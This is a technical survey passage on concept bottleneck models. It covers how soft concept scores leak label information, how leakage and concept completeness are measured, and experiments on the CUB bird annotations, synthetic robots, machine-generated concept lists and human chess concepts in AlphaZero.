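If a trained bottleneck model matches a black box, that does not show that its concepts are complete. The label predictor works from concept scores, and soft scores can carry information about the label that the concepts lack. This comparison is simpler than measuring completeness from the true concept values, which takes annotations and careful estimation, but it cannot replace that measurement.

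Take the marsh with two equally common sparrows, where the concept "striped chest" allows 80% accuracy and leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the species. Suppose the photographs identify the species, and a trained encoder gives these scores for "striped chest":

| Bird | Savannah | Le Conte's |
|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Plain chest | 0.01 | 0.02 |

To a person, scores of 0.91 and 0.92 both mean the chest is striped, and the encoder's scores are correct for every chest. But the last digit also identifies the species, so a label predictor flexible enough to use that digit classifies every bird correctly. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would lower its accuracy back to 80%.

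Joint training encourages such codes. Lowering a striped bird's score from 0.92 to 0.91 raises its concept loss by less than 0.02 bits, while the code as a whole lowers the species loss by 0.72 bits. Small shifts in a score have the same effect in real networks, though these don't work in decimal digits.

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as I(*Y*;Ĉ|*C*), the information that the scores add about the label once the true concept values are known. Because the encoder computes the scores from the photograph, the chain rule gives

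I(*Y*;*X*|*C*) = I(*Y*;Ĉ|*C*) + I(*Y*;*X*|*C*,Ĉ)

The left side is the missing information. The first term on the right is the part that leaks through the scores, and the second is the part the label predictor still lacks. In the marsh example, all 0.72 missing bits leak, so the second term is zero. A bottleneck model can therefore match a black box's accuracy either because its concepts are complete or because its scores leak the missing information.

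Comparing predictions from the scores with predictions from the true concept values can reveal some of this leakage. Without leakage, the scores are at best a noisy copy of the true values, so no predictor using the scores can do better than the best predictor using the true values. If a bottleneck model does better than that, its scores must contain leaked information.

Parisini and colleagues showed how well leakage can hide an incomplete concept list. They removed concepts from five datasets, cutting CUB's list from 112 to 22. With the shorter CUB list, the accuracy of a predictor trained on the true concept values fell from 100% to 84%. But across the datasets, jointly trained models with a low weight on concept accuracy did about as well with the incomplete lists as with the complete ones. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because it can make up for missing concepts,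 and also found that shortening CUB's list reduced accuracy more in models that limit leakage.

### The 2021 demonstrations

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) showed that the encoder's outputs carry more than the concepts. It attributed this leakage to joint training and suggested training the encoder without the task labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues then found, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), that leakage occurs even when the encoder is trained this way.

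Researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and set the task of telling odd digits from even ones. The only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both were false for every image, so their true values carried no information and allowed only 50% accuracy. The researchers trained the encoder first, then trained a label predictor on the encoder's two predicted concept probabilities, and it was right 69% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the scores leaked at least 0.11 bits of information about whether a digit was odd or even.

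Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Two images that are both clearly "not a 4" can still get slightly different scores because their shapes differ. The "is a 4" scores correlated at −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, and that component alone gave 86% accuracy on the odd-or-even task.

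In another experiment, the true values of three concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy on a synthetic task. The encoder got 87% of the concepts right, but a label predictor trained on its scores reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a model with no bottleneck. Anyone who saw only the last two figures might conclude that the concepts were nearly complete. Squeezing the scores into the range 0 to 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%, although the concepts were the same.

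They also tested a concept list known to be missing one concept. Each input had three hidden coordinates, and the label was "yes" if at least two were positive. The model had concepts for only two of the coordinates. Those two concepts determine the label in half the cases, and in the rest "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so they allow 75% accuracy (the paper puts the limit at about 83%). Jointly trained models exceeded 90% when the weight on concept accuracy was low. Each of the two concept scores also helped to predict the sign of the third coordinate, although all three coordinates were independent. An extra, unnamed score did not reliably capture the missing concept, and the named scores still leaked information.

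Finally, the researchers replaced the concepts with meaningless ones. For each concept, they split the space of MNIST images in two at random and labelled one side "yes" and the other "no". The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
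| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A model that worked directly from the pixels reached 99% accuracy. Accuracy with soft scores came closer to this as the number of concepts grew. Even with hard (yes-or-no) scores, 100 meaningless concepts gave 78%, so hard scores do not guarantee that a model's accuracy comes from what its concepts mean.

### How two linear layers become one

Many recent bottleneck models don't use human annotations. A language model proposes the concepts, and a network such as CLIP scores each image for each concept. In several of these designs, both halves of the bottleneck are linear. The encoder multiplies an image's embedding *z*, a list of *d* numbers, by a matrix *W*₁ with one row per concept. The label predictor multiplies the resulting scores by a second matrix *W*₂:

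*W*₂(*W*₁*z*) = (*W*₂*W*₁)*z*

The two matrices multiply into one, so the model is a linear classifier on the embedding. If *W*₁ has *d* linearly independent rows, the label predictor can reverse the first step and apply any linear classifier to the embedding, whatever the concepts are called.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the best way to tell cats from dogs is to check whether *z*₁ − *z*₂ is positive. The concept list consists of two irrelevant words, "magistrate" with the score *z*₁ + *z*₂ and "emperor" with the score *z*₁ + 2*z*₂. The label predictor only has to compute

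3 × magistrate − 2 × emperor = *z*₁ − *z*₂

and it classifies as well as if the concepts had been "whiskers" and "floppy ears".

With fewer than *d* concepts, the label predictor can use only classifiers that are combinations of the concept directions. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how much this costs when the directions are random. Let *w* be the weights of the linear classifier to be copied, and let *v* be the variance of the embeddings in the direction where they vary most. With *k* random concepts, the average squared error of the best copy is at most

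*v*(1 − *k*/*d*)‖*w*‖² for *k* < *d*, and 0 for *k* ≥ *d*

On average, *k* random directions capture a share *k*/*d* of the squared length of *w*, and only the remainder causes errors. With 512 dimensions, 256 random concepts halve the bound, and 512 reduce it to zero. The theorem concerns untrained concepts, so this doesn't require the encoder to learn anything.

### Random strings and Roman law

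*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* compared concepts that GPT-3 wrote for ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with two lists unrelated to the images. One held random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and the other held words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "jurisprudential". Linear bottleneck models exceeded 85% accuracy with either unrelated list. The random list had 2,500 entries and the GPT-3 list had 4,751. Both numbers are larger than the 2,048 numbers in each image's embedding, so neither list's length limited the models.

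The paper's remedy, part of a framework called CBM-Suite, is to give the encoder a hidden layer with a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. The ReLU prevents the matrices on either side of it from multiplying into a single matrix. With this change, replacing the GPT-3 concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points.

That still leaves accuracy near 60%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. The ReLU prevents the exact algebraic collapse, but the scores for random strings are still functions of the image and can still help to separate the classes. With the GPT-3 concepts, accuracy also fell, from 88.0% in the linear model to 82.3% in the nonlinear one, while a linear classifier on the embeddings reached 91.3%. Training the label predictor to imitate that classifier raised the nonlinear model to 85.6%, but the paper acknowledges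 that models trained this way still need to be checked for leakage.

CBM-Suite also includes a measure for judging a concept list before training. For each image, it takes the 100 concepts most similar to the image, turns their similarities into shares that sum to 1, and computes the entropy of those shares. A low value means a few concepts stand out. The highest possible value is ln 100, or about 4.61 nats.

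| Scoring network and dataset | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL, ImageNet100 | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| SAIL, CUB | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| CLIP, ImageNet100 | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| CLIP, CUB | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
| CLIP, Places365 (scenes) | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

With SAIL, another network that compares images with text, the relevant lists do clearly better on the photographs of objects. With CLIP, the difference nearly disappears, and the Roman law list does better than the real bird attributes on CUB. The paper nevertheless claims a clear separation between relevant and irrelevant lists for all the networks tested.

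Even with a network that separates the lists well, the measure shows whether the concepts are relevant but not whether they are sufficient. If two species differ only in the tail and the list has no concept for tails, the entropy can still be low because a few other concepts stand out in every photograph. A complete list would have a high entropy if many of its concepts applied equally to each photograph. A second version of the measure first averages the similarities over all images of a class, but it also doesn't check whether different classes have different concepts.

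### Allowing only a few concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues instead limit the number of effective concepts, the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. They set the limit at five, which is few enough for a person to inspect, and they expect random concepts to do badly under it. Their own model, VLG-CBM, learns its concepts from an object detector that marks where each one appears in an image. They compared it under this limit with an older label-free model and with an untrained, random concept layer.

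| Dataset and image network | Random layer | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The paper concludes that the limit controls leakage. The first three rows partly support this, but in the last row the random layer beats the label-free model by 15 points and comes within seven points of VLG-CBM. This is probably because ResNet-18 had already learned to tell these bird species apart, so even random combinations of its outputs were informative. The limit also applies to each class rather than to the whole model, so with 200 species and five concepts for each, the label predictor can still use all 512 random scores.

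Limiting the number of concepts in training makes short explanations more faithful to how the model decides. Many models use hundreds of concepts but show the user only the five most important. Deleting all but the five largest weights for each class changed the older label-free model's answer on 49% of the CUB images, and two other models' answers on 81% and 98%. It changed the answer of VLG-CBM, which was trained under the limit, on 0.1%.

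### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues estimate I(*Y*;Ĉ|*C*) as a difference between two log-losses. To test the estimate, they generated data in which some input features determined the concepts and others affected the scores and the label directly. They reduced the leakage in 30 steps by moving features from the second group to the first, and the estimates generally fell as they should. In a small follow-up, they trained bottleneck models on synthetic data, and the estimates also fell as the weight on concept accuracy rose.

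They suggest dividing the result by the missing information, I(*Y*;*X*|*C*). By the chain rule above, this ratio lies between 0 and 1. It measures the share of the missing information that leakage supplies, and it is undefined for a complete concept set, where the missing information is zero.

Parisini and colleagues instead examine the scores singly and in pairs. Their *concept-task leakage* is the extra information that one score carries about the label, compared with the true concept:

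CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;*Y*) − I(*C*ᵢ;*Y*)] / H(*Y*))

For the sparrow scores with the telltale last digit, this is (1 − 0.28)/1 = 0.72. Their *inter-concept leakage* is the extra information that two scores carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(*C*ᵢ;*C*ⱼ)/√(H(*C*ᵢ)H(*C*ⱼ)))

This compares different concepts, because a score cannot carry more information about its own yes-or-no concept than that concept's entropy. Both measures are then averaged over the whole list.

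The researchers first tested the two leakage measures on pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. On images of three-dimensional shapes, two models predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as a predictor trained on true values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Both measures were higher for the model that fell short.

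Parisini and colleagues then compared the measures with this shortfall across many models on eight versions of five datasets. Concept-task leakage correlated with the shortfall at between 0.49 and 0.84, and the correlation was statistically significant in all eight cases. Inter-concept leakage correlated with it at between 0.41 and 0.86, and the correlation was significant in five. The comparison can confirm only leakage that replacing the scores reveals, and they acknowledge that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak.

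They also used the measures to look for causes of leakage. Leakage was higher with an incomplete concept list in 14 of 15 comparisons. It was also higher in seven of nine comparisons when the concepts determined the label but a linear label predictor could not represent the relationship. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, and a low weight on concept accuracy increased leakage.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to a model that sorts illustrated news articles into categories. The model was 98.1% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the same network without a bottleneck. Concepts that the model predicted poorly leaked more information about the category, and concepts that leaked more also tended to share more information with each other. But the "true" concept values in this study were similarity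 scores from other networks. If those scores already contained extra information about the category, the measures would count it as part of the concept and underestimate the leakage.

### What single scores do not show

Several scores can together carry information that none of them carries alone. Suppose two concepts are unrelated to the species and to each other. Half the photographs of each species are sunny and half are cloudy, and the last digit of the first score is 1 for sunny photographs and 2 for cloudy ones. The last digit of the second score is also 1 or 2, and it matches the first digit if the bird is a Savannah sparrow and differs if it is a Le Conte's. Each digit alone is equally likely to be 1 or 2 for either species, but comparing the two identifies the species of every bird.

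The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. In an earlier example, a bird belonged to the first species if its wing and tail had the same colour, and odd lighting hid the colours but not whether they matched. Suppose the encoder sets both scores to 0.6 for a match and 0.4 for a mismatch. Each score now identifies the species, which neither true concept could do alone. But the two true concepts together already determine the species, so the scores add no further information about it.

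| Invented case | I(*Y*;Ĉ\|*C*), in bits | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, last digit gives the species | 0.72 | 0.72 | only one concept |
| Two scores, digits match or differ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wing and tail, 0.6 or 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the joint measure can show how much the scores make up for concepts missing from the list. The measures for single concepts and pairs are better at showing that a score no longer means what its name suggests.

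Averaging across scores can also make leakage look small. With 200 equally common labels, an extra 0.05 bits in each of 112 scores gives an average concept-task leakage below 0.01, but the extra information adds up to 5.6 bits if it does not overlap between scores. However, estimating the joint leakage from so many scores is much harder.

### Checks a reader can ask for

A control with random concepts needs no annotations. It should use the same image network, number of concepts and limit on concepts per class as the real model. Meaningless concepts can reach the control's accuracy, so only the real model's accuracy above that level can be evidence for the chosen list. In the last row of the VLG-CBM comparison, seven of the 76 points are above it.

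Hard scores remove any information hidden in the decimals, but a fair comparison requires retraining the label predictor on the rounded values. A drop in accuracy does not prove leakage, because rounding also discards real uncertainty about the concepts. Hard scores can still leak. In the marsh example, an encoder could report a striped chest for every Savannah sparrow and a plain one for every Le Conte's. It would misreport 20% of the chests, but its scores would identify every bird's species correctly. A hard score can leak only through errors like these, so the concept accuracy limits how much it can leak.

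A third check is to train a new classifier, or probe, on only the scores that a user can see, at the precision shown. If the probe is much less accurate than the model, the visible scores do not account for the model's answers. This check matters most for models that show one number per concept but pass more information to the label predictor. Concept embedding models, for example, pass a whole vector for each concept. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which such models kept essentially the same accuracy on CUB after losing up to 90% of their concepts.

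The same kind of probe should also be trained on the true concept values as a baseline. If it does better on the visible scores, those scores probably leak. Saralajew and colleagues' probe, for example, was right 37.5% of the time on CUB's original annotations. Label-free models have no true values to compare with, so Parisini and colleagues recommend testing these models on datasets where people have annotated the concepts.

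## What measured concept sets leave out

If a dataset has human concept annotations, researchers can test completeness directly by predicting the label from them. CUB has two sets of annotations for the same concepts, and the test gives opposite results on them.

### Two sets of labels for the same birds

CUB's 112 concepts are complete with the majority-vote labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species. Each of the 200 species has a different list of values, so the list identifies the species. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) treats CUB as complete for this reason. It also treats AwA2 as complete. AwA2 contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and each kind has a single profile of 85 attributes.

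This kind of completeness doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. If someone gave each species 112 random yes-or-no values, two species would almost never get the same list, so the concept set would be just as complete.

Because each species has a fixed list of 112 attribute values, a model that recognises the species by any means could fill in the list from a table and reach 100% concept accuracy without checking a single attribute. Saralajew and colleagues took a concept embedding model, which passes on a whole vector for each concept, and rounded the scores it shows to users. They picked the species whose list differed from the rounded scores in the fewest places. This was the right species for 70.5% of the test photographs, and the closest list differed in about four of the 112 places on average.

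The per-image labels agree with the majority-vote labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The crowd workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement, since agreement rises only to 84% among the roughly 55% of answers they marked as definite.

Saralajew and colleagues give three reasons for the mismatch. The majority-vote label lists the colour of a bird's legs or tail even when they are out of sight. The vote also erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Finally, workers make mistakes, as when one marked attributes of the body and tail for a photograph that shows only a bird's head.

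In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute that, according to the vote, the species lacks. A hidden part should normally make the worker miss an attribute that the species has, so hidden parts probably explain no more than about a third of the mismatch.

Bottleneck models trained on the majority-vote labels get about 95% of concept values right. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would get 82% right. Saralajew and colleagues infer that models can score well above 82% only by predicting unseen attributes from what the species usually looks like. This probably explains much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it, because a model that identifies a bird's attributes correctly will also disagree with a worker who made a mistake.

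When the researchers trained classifiers on the per-image values alone, the best one identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing and more than 70% for many published bottleneck models.

The researchers treat 37.5% as a reference point, not a ceiling. Workers' mistakes hide information that the attributes carry, and yes-or-no answers omit details that a model could legitimately use, such as how strongly a beak curves. The classifiers also had only 4,796 training photographs, about 24 per species, so more data might raise the figure. Keeping only the definite annotations lowered accuracy to about 25%, because the filter removed useful information along with the noise.

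### Where the extra accuracy comes from

A model can exceed the reference point if its label predictor receives information missing from the visible concept scores, or if the scores contain more information about the species than the annotations do. Saralajew and colleagues tested for both.

They trained an ordinary bottleneck model and a concept embedding model on each set of labels, then trained probes to predict the species from the concept scores alone.

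| Model | Training labels | Model's accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | majority-vote | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Embedding model | majority-vote | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding model | per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

For the embedding model, a probe on the scores is 7 points less accurate than the model itself when trained with majority-vote labels, and 15 points less accurate with per-image labels. A probe on the model's internal vectors closes nearly all of this gap, with accuracies of 75.0% and 68.6%. The missing information is therefore in the vectors, and a person who reads only the scores cannot see it.

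The ordinary bottleneck is designed without a second path. Its small gaps may arise because its label predictor was trained together with the encoder, while the probe was trained afterwards on fixed scores.

These gaps account for only a small part of the extra accuracy. With majority-vote labels, the visible scores alone identify about 69% of the birds, compared with 37.5% from the annotations. Even the rounded scores of the ordinary bottleneck trained on per-image labels identify 52%. This bottleneck's encoder may be using the general look of the species, or it may have averaged out the workers' mistakes by learning from thousands of photographs. The probes cannot distinguish these explanations.

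The researchers therefore restricted how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They used BagNet, a network that computes its features separately for small square patches, and set each concept's score to its best match in any one patch. They trained the encoder only on the majority-vote concept labels, without species labels. A linear probe then predicted the species from the scores.

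| Visible patch (images are 224 × 224 pixels) | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores contain about as much information about the species as the annotations. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside the patch needed to identify a concept.

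Some of the fall occurs because small patches also remove legitimate evidence. A 9-pixel patch cannot show the shape of a beak, for example, and the falling concept accuracy confirms this loss. The researchers regard 33 pixels as the smallest size that still predicts concepts reliably, and they note that the networks differ in more than patch size. The match with the annotations is also loose, since the two versions of the 33-pixel model lie on either side of 37.5%. The version trained on per-image labels identified only 25% of the birds from its scores.

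Training on the species as well as the concepts raised the 33-pixel model's species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The extra species accuracy came from concept scores that no longer matched their concepts.

### What the scores respond to

Even a score that depends on one small patch may depend on the wrong patch. Saralajew and colleagues located the patch that each score depended on in the 33-pixel model and checked whether its centre was within about 34 pixels of the body part named in the concept.

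| Part named in the concept | Majority-vote labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on majority-vote labels, the model mostly used the head to predict the colour of the wings and tail. Majority voting gives every photograph of a species the same tail label, whether or not the tail is visible, so a distinctive head predicts that label as well as the tail does. Per-image labels weakened this shortcut, but the model still rarely used the tail or legs.

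The researchers also blurred the body part that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the score fell by an average of 0.44, compared with 0.08 when they blurred a random region. In the embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, it fell by an average of 0.03, only about 0.02 more than for a random region. Yet blurring the part changed the embedding model's answer in 19% of cases, and someone inspecting the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

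This also affects corrections. If the score for "yellow wing" depends mainly on the head, the label predictor learns to use it as evidence from the head. A person who looks at the wing and corrects the score supplies a value with a different meaning. This gives a reason to expect corrections to fail, but the audit did not test how often they do.

### Robots with a known rule

Nobody knows the exact rule that links CUB's attributes to its species, or the true value of every attribute in every photograph. The audit therefore cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from gaps in the list and how much from label errors. Skirzyński and colleagues, who also built the Sudoku task, avoided this problem by inventing both the objects and the rule.

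The task is to sort pictures of robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. The 7,680 robots differ in nine body parts, and a formula gives each robot a score:

- A closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae and triangular ears add 6 points each.
- Pointy feet add 8 points.
- Knees subtract 3 points and elbows subtract 2.
- Every robot then loses 16.5 points, which makes the two types equally common.

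Robots with a positive score are usually Glorps. Chance has a noticeable effect only when the score is half a point from zero, which is true of 8% of robots. Someone who knew every feature would classify robots correctly 99% of the time.

The researchers' reference list, which they call the oracle set, has seven concepts and covers every part in the formula except the elbows. It is not strictly complete for the rule, because working through the formula without the elbows gives a maximum accuracy of about 93%. The list may still be complete for the pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. The encoder detects knees no better than chance, and if elbows are equally hard to see, the pictures add no information about them and I(*Y*;*X*|*C*) is zero.

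With this list, the bottleneck model was right 84.5% of the time before any correction and 92.0% once every concept was correct. The black-box model reached 88%. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised the bottleneck model's accuracy to 91.8%, and the concept that most often needed correction was "has knees".

The lead over the black box depends partly on outside knowledge. If the pictures show neither knees nor elbows, the formula limits any model that uses only the pictures to about 91%. Whoever supplies the value for the knees adds information that the pictures don't contain.

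### A list drawn up from a sample

People usually write a concept list by looking at examples, which may not include every case. The robots have ten types of foot, five pointy and five flat. Skirzyński and colleagues drew a training sample with only six of the ten types. They assumed that annotators would list each of these six as a separate concept without noticing that only the difference between pointy and flat matters. The resulting list of 12 "discovered" concepts has six for the feet and six for other parts.

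In the test, 40% of the robots had one of the four unlisted foot types, so all six foot concepts were false for them. These values were correct, but they didn't show whether the feet were pointy.

With every concept corrected, the model was right on 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. Its overall accuracy was 85.7%, about two points below the black box's. The model with the seven-concept list was right on 91% of the robots with unfamiliar feet.

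The formula confirms that the incomplete concept list limits accuracy. Without knowing the foot shape or the elbows, even a predictor that used the exact formula could be right on only about 77% of robots. The trained label predictor had already reached that limit, so more training or a larger network could not have improved its accuracy.

The researchers also tested three designs that give the label predictor more information from the image. None did better than the black box with the discovered list, even when every concept was correct. The concept embedding model's vectors contained the missing information, but in a different form for unfamiliar feet. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could use the vectors to tell pointy feet from flat ones 99% of the time. Probes trained on familiar feet were between 30% and 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run.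 The label predictor had also learned only from familiar feet, so it made little use of this information.

### Lists made by machines

Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced the annotators with software. In one version, CLIP supplied the values of the 12 discovered concepts. In another, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the concepts, and in a third, CLIP ranked single words. In the table, the first two lists use an ordinary bottleneck, and the other three use a label-free bottleneck, which learns its concepts from CLIP.

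| Concept list | Before correction | Every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Seven concepts from the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Twelve discovered concepts | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Discovered concepts, values from CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

Corrections made the models with machine-made lists worse. With CLIP's values, replacing the scores brought accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing.

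To find out why, the researchers repeated the corrections with each model's own answers, rounded to "yes" or "no". This changed none of the yes-or-no values, so a label predictor that used only those values would have given the same answer as before. The next table shows the results for the robots that the procedure selected for correction, averaged over different limits on the number of corrections.

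| Concept list | Change with the model's own answers | Change with the correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Seven concepts from the rule | 0 points | +25.4 points |
| Twelve discovered concepts | 0 points | +27.7 points |
| Discovered concepts, values from CLIP | −11.3 points | −14.7 points |
| Concepts written by a language model | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 points | −5.2 points |

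With the machine-made lists, replacing the scores with the model's own answers did about as much harm as replacing them with the supposedly correct ones. The researchers conclude that these models relied on leakage, which replacing the scores destroys.

If accuracy had instead fallen mainly because rounding discards real uncertainty, supplying the correct values should have made up for the loss. This happened with the embedding model on the seven-concept list, where the model's own answers lowered accuracy by 16.4 points and the correct values raised it by 18.0. Accuracy did not recover in this way on the machine-made lists.

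The pattern was similar in real images. Derm7pt is a set of skin-lesion photographs in which clinicians annotated seven concepts. Correcting all seven concepts raised a bottleneck model's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free model started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image and ended at 68.8%.

The contrast was greater on CUB, in a test with 25 species and per-image labels for all 312 attributes. After correction, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% for the model with human annotations but fell from 84.8% to 44.5% for the label-free model. These results come from a single training run. The label-free model was more accurate before correction, but its accuracy depended on more than the concept values it showed. The human annotations also had limits. Even with all 312 attributes corrected and only 25 species to choose from, the model using them misidentified almost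 three in ten birds.

### Which gaps more annotation would close

Other datasets share CUB's problems. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept bottlenecks. They found noisy annotations in most of them and missing values in at least half. Concept sets also fall short for reasons other than noise, and more annotation does not help with all of them.

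**Annotation noise** is the easiest to reduce. Suppose workers each get a concept wrong 15% of the time, independently of one another. If they label the same photograph, the majority of three is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of five less than 3%. CUB's majority-vote labels instead combine answers about different photographs of a species. This reduces noise but gives all those photographs the same labels, which then work as a lookup key for the species. Getting one more opinion on each of the 112 concepts in every CUB photograph would take about 1.3 million judgements, and would not correct mistakes that most workers share, such as misunderstanding the name of a beak shape.

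**A property that is not visible** needs a better picture or a person who knows the answer. For example, more labels for "has knees" cannot teach an encoder to find the robots' knees in a picture that doesn't show them. A sharper picture may not be enough either. When Skirzyński and colleagues asked a language model to correct the concepts using larger images, 224 pixels wide, it was right about the knees only half the time. The model and a simulated expert both answered about 80% of all concept questions correctly, but the expert was equally reliable on every concept. The model recovered only 11% of the accuracy that perfect corrections would have added, while the expert recovered 42%.

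Listing an invisible concept can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers made the label predictor ignore the knees, the robot model became more accurate before correction because it no longer relied on guesses about them. The gain from correcting every concept then shrank from about 8 points to 1 or 2. Whether to list such a concept depends on whether someone will be available to supply its value.

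**An unlisted property** stays missing however carefully people annotate the listed ones. For the robots, the missing property is the elbows. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of classifying an animal as a reptile without a concept for scales. The remedy is to add the missing concept and annotate it for every example.

A language model can easily suggest new concepts, but Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that this is enough. He notes that label-free models still tend to be less accurate than black boxes in their developers' own tests, and infers that their concept lists lack information. Poor concept scores can also cause such a gap. For example, the robot model lost almost 6 points before correction when CLIP supplied the values for the same 12 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that specialised tasks may need concepts that are hard to put into words or that general-purpose models cannot recognise.

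**Concepts of the wrong grain** describe a relevant property too coarsely or too finely. "Curved beak" is too coarse if two species differ in how strongly their beaks curve. More yes-or-no labels for that concept would not record the difference, so annotators would need a scale or several narrower concepts. The robots' foot types are too fine. A list of all ten would be complete, because each type is either pointy or flat, but the model would have to learn the effect of each one separately. The single concept "pointy feet" carries the same information about which type of robot it is and also covers foot types nobody has seen yet.

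**Cases absent from the sample** require new examples. Annotating another thousand robots with the same six foot types would not reveal the other four. A more varied sample would reveal them if someone also revised the list. Annotators who only filled in the existing concepts would mark all six foot types as false for the new robots. Robots marked this way are the ones worth examining when extending the list.

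## Computation for which people have no concepts

Annotators could fill many of the gaps described so far by adding concepts they had missed, such as elbows, scales and notched tails, which people already have words for. But a highly capable model may also use properties that nobody has named, in which case a list written by people could stay incomplete however long they worked on it.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess better than any person, offers a good test. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an evaluation between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). A search then uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The network learned only from games the program played against itself, so it can't have picked up human concepts by imitation.

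Human vocabulary is already complete for chess in the sense that it can describe the network's whole input, but nobody can read the best move off that description. The description is a list of statements any player can check, such as "There is a white knight on f3", with a few extra facts such as castling rights and recent moves. Given this list, the missing information is zero for every question about the position, including which move is best. People still lack usable information, in the sense of Xu and colleagues, which here would be a list of concepts from which a person could work out the program's evaluation or its move.

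### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in the network's activations. They defined each concept as a function that a computer can calculate for any position. Some concepts, such as "king safety" and "mobility" (how freely the pieces can move), came from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

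For each concept, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions. They repeated this for every block of the network and at many points in training. For concepts with numerical values, they scored the probes by *r*², which is 1 for a probe that predicts perfectly and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

Many human concepts turned out to be present in AlphaZero's network. According to a longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), probes for Stockfish's overall score reached an *r*² above 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 blocks. For many concepts, accuracy was low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. Probes on the raw position or on an untrained network usually did much worse. McGrath and colleagues interpret the rise in accuracy as an increase in *V*-information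 for a reader limited to linear predictors, because computation cannot add mutual information.

These probes predict concepts from activations, whereas completeness requires predicting the network's answer from the concepts. A network could compute king safety along with many things that chess players have no name for, and the probe for king safety would still succeed.

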